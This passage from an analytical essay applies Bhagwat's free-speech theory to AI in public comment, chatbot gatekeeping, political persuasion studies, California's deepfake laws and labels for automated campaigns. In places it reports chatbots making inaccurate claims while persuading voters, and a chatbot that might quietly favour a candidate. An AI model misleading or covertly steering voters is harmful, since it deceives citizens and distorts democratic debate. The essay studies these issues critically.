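Officials are listeners too, so if an AI agent finds a mistake in an agency's cost estimate, the correction is useful to them even if no citizen asked for it. But officials also learn from a mass petition how many people care about an issue. Bhagwat says they take notice when citizens combine and show that there are many of them. An agency could therefore consider the AI agent's correction without counting the agent as a member of the public.

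California has adopted a version of this distinction. Under its new law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" for the purposes of several state laws on public comment, open meetings and government records. The bill passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it in September 2026. People may still use AI to take part on their own behalf if they do so at roughly the volume and frequency of an ordinary person. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency.

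Bhagwat's theory gives the strongest support to the ban on pretending, and existing doctrine probably allows it too. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that lies do not automatically lose First Amendment protection, but the lead opinion accepted laws against lying to government officials. Oddly, the ban covers only fakes made with AI, so a contractor who copied names from a database by ordinary means would be liable only under some other law.

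The volume limit is harder to defend because officials may be tempted to call a persistent critic's letters excessive, and persistent critics are among those who most need the right to petition. The permission to use AI also mentions only natural persons. Associations still count as "persons" under the public records law, but it is less clear how heavily the tenants' group could rely on its chatbot.

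### The cost of checking who people are

The South Coast district is considering human verification for every comment, which could discourage the people who most need an easy way to take part. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, says online comments opened the process to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities, and that fear of data leaks may discourage some people. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed California's bill, arguing that it raised barriers to participation and did little about fraud.

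Parts of Bhagwat's theory strengthen this objection. If petitioning matters most to people without a vote, an agency that checks names against the electoral roll would exclude many of those people. *NAACP v. Alabama* also suggests that people may stay silent if joining a cause means identifying themselves to a hostile government. But his history supports anonymity less for petitions than for membership, because the great petition drives collected signatures.

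The best reply in the theory's defense is that impersonation harms these citizens too. A forged letter attributes to someone a political opinion she may not hold, and each discovered forgery makes officials more likely to dismiss genuine letters. Agencies could limit the burden by reading anonymous comments for their arguments and verifying people only when a campaign wants officials to consider how many people support it. Nader Afzalan, who studies technology and public participation at Berkeley, suggests confirming people's identities before letting them comment anonymously. An association could also vouch for its members, so that poorer residents would not each have to produce documents.

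This would still favour people who belong to groups. An isolated person who feared identification would have her argument read, but her support would not be counted. Asking for a ZIP code, as Hickler proposes, is less intrusive, but it would not stop a contractor who already has a list of names and addresses. Confirming consent when a comment arrives seems more promising than checking later, since 167 of the 172 people the South Coast district contacted never replied.

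## Whether AI-generated content helps or harms democratic debate

Forged letters can mislead officials, but most AI output goes to citizens, as answers, adverts and videos. Bhagwat has written a good deal about how the internet has affected debate among citizens. He focuses on social media rather than chatbots, but much of his argument concerns who controls what people hear, which matters for AI too.

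### Too many voices and too few shared facts

In *Cacophony*, the fifth chapter of his book, Bhagwat (2020) argues that the internet let any citizen reach a potentially vast audience and weakened the editors and political leaders who used to control the flow of news. In his account, this produced a din of voices, political polarisation and a loss of agreement on basic facts, rather than the revival of democracy that many people had hoped for.

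The next chapter, *DeSiloing* (2020), is about isolation. American clubs and societies, even those with no political purpose, once brought together people with different politics. Drawing on Robert Putnam, Bhagwat argues that this civil society has collapsed and that people have withdrawn into narrow groups that share their values. He thinks the internet has made this much worse. He wants to rebuild associations rather than censor speech. He suggests surviving groups such as book clubs and beer groups as models, and hopes the internet can help. For disputes about facts, he proposes relying more on crowd-sourcing, as Wikipedia does.

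By 2025 Bhagwat was less sure that technology was to blame. In the introduction to *Killing the Messenger*, he traces polarisation back at least to the 1990s and suspects that Fox News did more to speed it up than social media did. He compares today's alarm with earlier panics over printing, comic books and films. The Supreme Court did not give films First Amendment protection until 1952. He says social media may have made old problems worse, but nobody really knows. His case against regulating it therefore rests more on what ordinary citizens would lose, the ability to reach large audiences without an editor's permission, than on social media being harmless.

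Bhagwat welcomes cheap speech because it empowers ordinary people, but AI provides that benefit only in part. Someone who struggles to write can use a chatbot to produce a clear article about her landlord and so join public debate. A campaign that already takes part in the debate can also use the same software to produce messages that appear to come from ten thousand people, which adds no new participants.

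Past mistaken panics, such as the one over comic books, are a good reason to ask for proof before regulating AI, but they cannot show that a new technology is safe.

### Why nobody should be the judge of truth

Some critics want platforms to filter out falsehoods, as newspapers and broadcasters once did. Bhagwat (2024), in *The New Gatekeepers?*, defines gatekeepers as institutions that control what the general public sees "without great effort on the audience's part". For much of the twentieth century these were the big newspapers and later the three television networks. A 1972 poll named the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite the most trusted man in America. Bhagwat thinks that Cronkite earned that trust but that it also depended on viewers having few other voices to hear. They had little chance to learn what the networks left out, such as President Kennedy's affairs or the CIA's secret coups.

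Bhagwat gives several reasons why platforms would be bad at judging what is true. They make money by showing people what interests them, whether or not it is true, and they employ engineers rather than journalists or scientists. When they have relied on experts, the results have sometimes been embarrassing, as when they labelled the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory as misinformation. Bhagwat accepts that there are plain facts, such as that vaccines do not cause autism. But he thinks many supposedly factual disputes, such as whether schools needed to close for so long, are about judgement.

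Bhagwat trusts the state even less than he trusts private platform owners. He says officials cannot order platforms to remove intentional lies, because the First Amendment generally protects even those. Owners also have less power over speakers than governments do. Elon Musk can ban a word from X, but he cannot imprison anyone for using it, and people can still use it elsewhere. In 2024, Brazil's supreme court blocked X nationwide.

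### The chatbot as a gatekeeper

A chatbot fits Bhagwat's definition of a gatekeeper better than a social media platform does. A platform shows a user many people's posts, so she can see that they disagree, while a chatbot gives her one answer and she may never learn which sources or arguments it omitted. She could check the answer against another chatbot or a newspaper, so the chatbot does not have the networks' old monopoly. But the definition depends on effort, and most people probably won't check most answers.

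Some of Bhagwat's objections to platforms are weaker when applied to chatbot companies. He argues that platforms lack expertise partly because they "do not themselves generate content". Chatbot companies do, so they have more reason to hire specialists and care about accuracy, at least where customers can tell when an answer is wrong. On political questions, telling customers what they want to hear may be more profitable. Even expertise would not satisfy Bhagwat, because his final objection is to having gatekeepers at all. He thinks citizens should work out their disagreements through open argument.

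Personalised answers can make mistakes harder to correct than they were on network television. Cronkite told all his viewers the same thing, so millions of people could notice a mistake and argue about it. If a chatbot describes a tax proposal differently to each voter, a rival may never see the version that needs correcting. A few companies could then control the information while each citizen sees only her own version of it, which would combine the two conditions Bhagwat criticises.

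### Evidence from experiments

Two large studies published in December 2025 show that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. Supplying a lot of information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

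In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a real election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

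Under Bhagwat's theory, citizens are supposed to try to change each other's minds, so persuasion is not in itself a harm. On this view, debate has worked as it should when a voter changes sides after hearing accurate evidence. The loss of accuracy is more troubling. So is the finding that training and instructions matter so much, because the company or campaign running the chatbot controls both. The effect is probably smaller in an ordinary campaign than in these experiments, because participants had agreed to have the conversation and many voters would not bother. But people who already use a chatbot every day would need no persuading to use one.

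There is also evidence that AI can help citizens deliberate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher of public debate. Members of small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

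This use of AI fits Bhagwat's remedy quite well. The participants supply the opinions and objections, and the software acts somewhat like a good meeting chair. But a 56% preference is modest, and agreeing on a statement is not the same as forming a lasting association. People who meet in a book club get to know each other and may later campaign together, which may not happen in an online group whose members exchange views only through software.

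### California's election deepfake laws

California passed two laws against election deepfakes in 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan", challenged both. One of them, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed digitally made or altered audio and video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It banned fakes of a candidate or elected official that were likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances, and fakes of election officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Almost anyone who received such a fake could sue a person who distributed it, even one who had only reposted it. Satire was legal only if it carried a disclaimer saying it was manipulated.

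In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839. Judge John Mendez found that the law discriminated by subject, viewpoint and speaker. It banned fakes that made a candidate look worse but allowed ones that made the same candidate look better. Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters had more lenient rules than Kohls, a plaintiff. The law also reached well beyond defamation and fraud, because it required no proof that a fake had harmed or deceived anyone.

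Mendez therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. But he held that the state had not used the least restrictive means, because it could instead rely on existing defamation and privacy law, ban only demonstrable falsehoods about matters such as when and where to vote, or encourage fact-checking. For fact-checking, the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, through which X users add corrections to posts, and to Grok, an AI chatbot.

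Community Notes is close to the crowd-sourced checking that Bhagwat recommends. Grok fits that recommendation less well because one company controls it, and if the public relied on it to settle disputes, it would become another gatekeeper. Still, Grok's role in the case shows that the same technology can make a fake and help to expose it.

AB 2655 required large platforms to block some deceptive election content near an election, label other content and give users a way to report it. Mendez held in August 2025 that Section 230 overrode the law, because California was making platforms responsible for what other people had posted. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. Congress could remove the Section 230 obstacle by amending that statute, but a new law would still face Bhagwat's objection to making platforms censor on the state's behalf.

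Both results fit his theory. AB 2839 illustrates his warning about officials' incentives well, because elected politicians wrote a law that protected candidates and officials from damaging fakes but did not restrict flattering ones. His openness to a law on pornographic deepfakes is consistent with the theory, because those fakes injure identifiable people. A narrow ban on false polling dates also seems compatible with it, since an election's date is one of the few political facts that nobody can reasonably dispute.

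The ruling is less convincing about alternatives to the law. A defamation case can take years, and a fake released two days before an election may mislead voters before anyone corrects it. California's expert said that such material spreads too quickly for governments to counteract. Mendez answered that the state had to show the alternatives would fail, so any doubt about whether corrections work counted against the law. Strict scrutiny is meant to work this way, but it leaves some voters deceived.

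### Bans, labels and disclosure for automated campaigns

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay about Stephen Thaler's imaginary electioneering machine proposes a way to uphold a ban on autonomous AI campaigning. It borrows a U.S. Copyright Office test based on how much a human contributed to a work and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten her own article would pass, but a campaign operative who gives a swarm of agents a general goal and leaves them to write and post thousands of messages would not. The First Amendment would therefore not cover the swarm's messages, and the ban would avoid strict scrutiny.

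The copyright test identifies a real difference, but it doesn't suit a theory about citizenship. Copyright rewards people for creating something, while political participation often requires only that a person adopt what someone else wrote, as the signers of the antislavery petitions did. Bhagwat's theory would do better to ask whether a person knowingly adopted the message.

The essay also suggests that speakers could prove their contribution by producing chat logs and earlier drafts. Bhagwat's account of officials' motives is a strong reason to resist this. A mayor's critic should not have to show her private drafts to a government lawyer before she can publish. The proposed presumption in favour of human speakers would reduce this danger, but in borderline cases people would still need some evidence before it applied.

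A ban limited to messages that no person has read or approved would avoid most of these problems. It would still single out election speech, and it would deprive voters of messages that might be true and useful, which matters if the theory protects speech for the information it gives them. A state would have to explain why labeling the messages as AI-generated wouldn't be enough.

Labels are easier to defend. A voter who sees "This account is automated" learns that she is not hearing from a neighbour, and she can still consider the argument. Labelling everything made with AI would be much less helpful, because the same label would apply to a journalist who used AI to correct her grammar and to the operator of a swarm of automated accounts. A label can also take up so much space that it obscures the speech. In 2024 Mendez found that the disclaimer AB 2839 required, in lettering as large as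 any other text, would have filled the screen in one of Kohls's videos. A parody also loses much of its point if it has to begin with an explanation.

Disclosure duties vary even more in how much they demand. Requiring a campaign to report that it runs five hundred automated accounts would impose little burden and would help voters judge how much support it has. Requiring an individual to reveal her name is riskier, since the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). A duty to explain every decision could be unworkable. Bhagwat notes that Facebook reportedly reviews three million flagged items a day, and that having to give detailed explanations might lead it to stop moderating. A chatbot company would face the same difficulty if it had to justify every political answer.

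### Private manipulation and state control

Critics can fairly say that Bhagwat's remedies are too slow for AI. He quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's view that the answer to false speech is more speech, but Brandeis said this applies only if there is time for discussion to expose the falsehood. Rebuilding clubs and societies may take decades, while a campaign can launch a swarm in an afternoon. More speech is also a poor answer to someone who floods a debate with speech. Bhagwat concedes that Brandeis's optimism about open debate was probably unjustified.

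Bhagwat replies that state control would be worse. He criticises a 2021 bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar that would have removed platforms' Section 230 protection for health misinformation that their algorithms promoted during a public health emergency. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would have issued guidance on what counted as misinformation. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom Bhagwat describes as an active anti-vaccine propagandist, became Secretary. People who want officials to police AI's political claims should expect their opponents to hold the same power eventually.

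This argument seems decisive against laws that let officials judge whether political content is true. It is much weaker against a rule that automated accounts identify themselves, because officials can enforce that rule without deciding who is right about vaccines or taxes. Bhagwat's presumption against regulating new technologies would still require evidence of harm and careful drafting, but his theory gives citizens good reason to want to know whether they are arguing with other citizens.

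A chatbot that quietly favours a candidate is the hardest case, because users may already know it is a machine and still not notice the bias. Training and instructions strongly affect persuasion, so it could be fair to make a company disclose that it had told its chatbot to promote someone. But officials would need to inspect the company's instructions to enforce that duty, and Bhagwat warns that general powers to examine a publisher's editorial process may be unconstitutional. Independent researchers could instead ask the chatbot the same questions many times and publish any pattern they found, which would expose some bias without giving officials access to the company's files.
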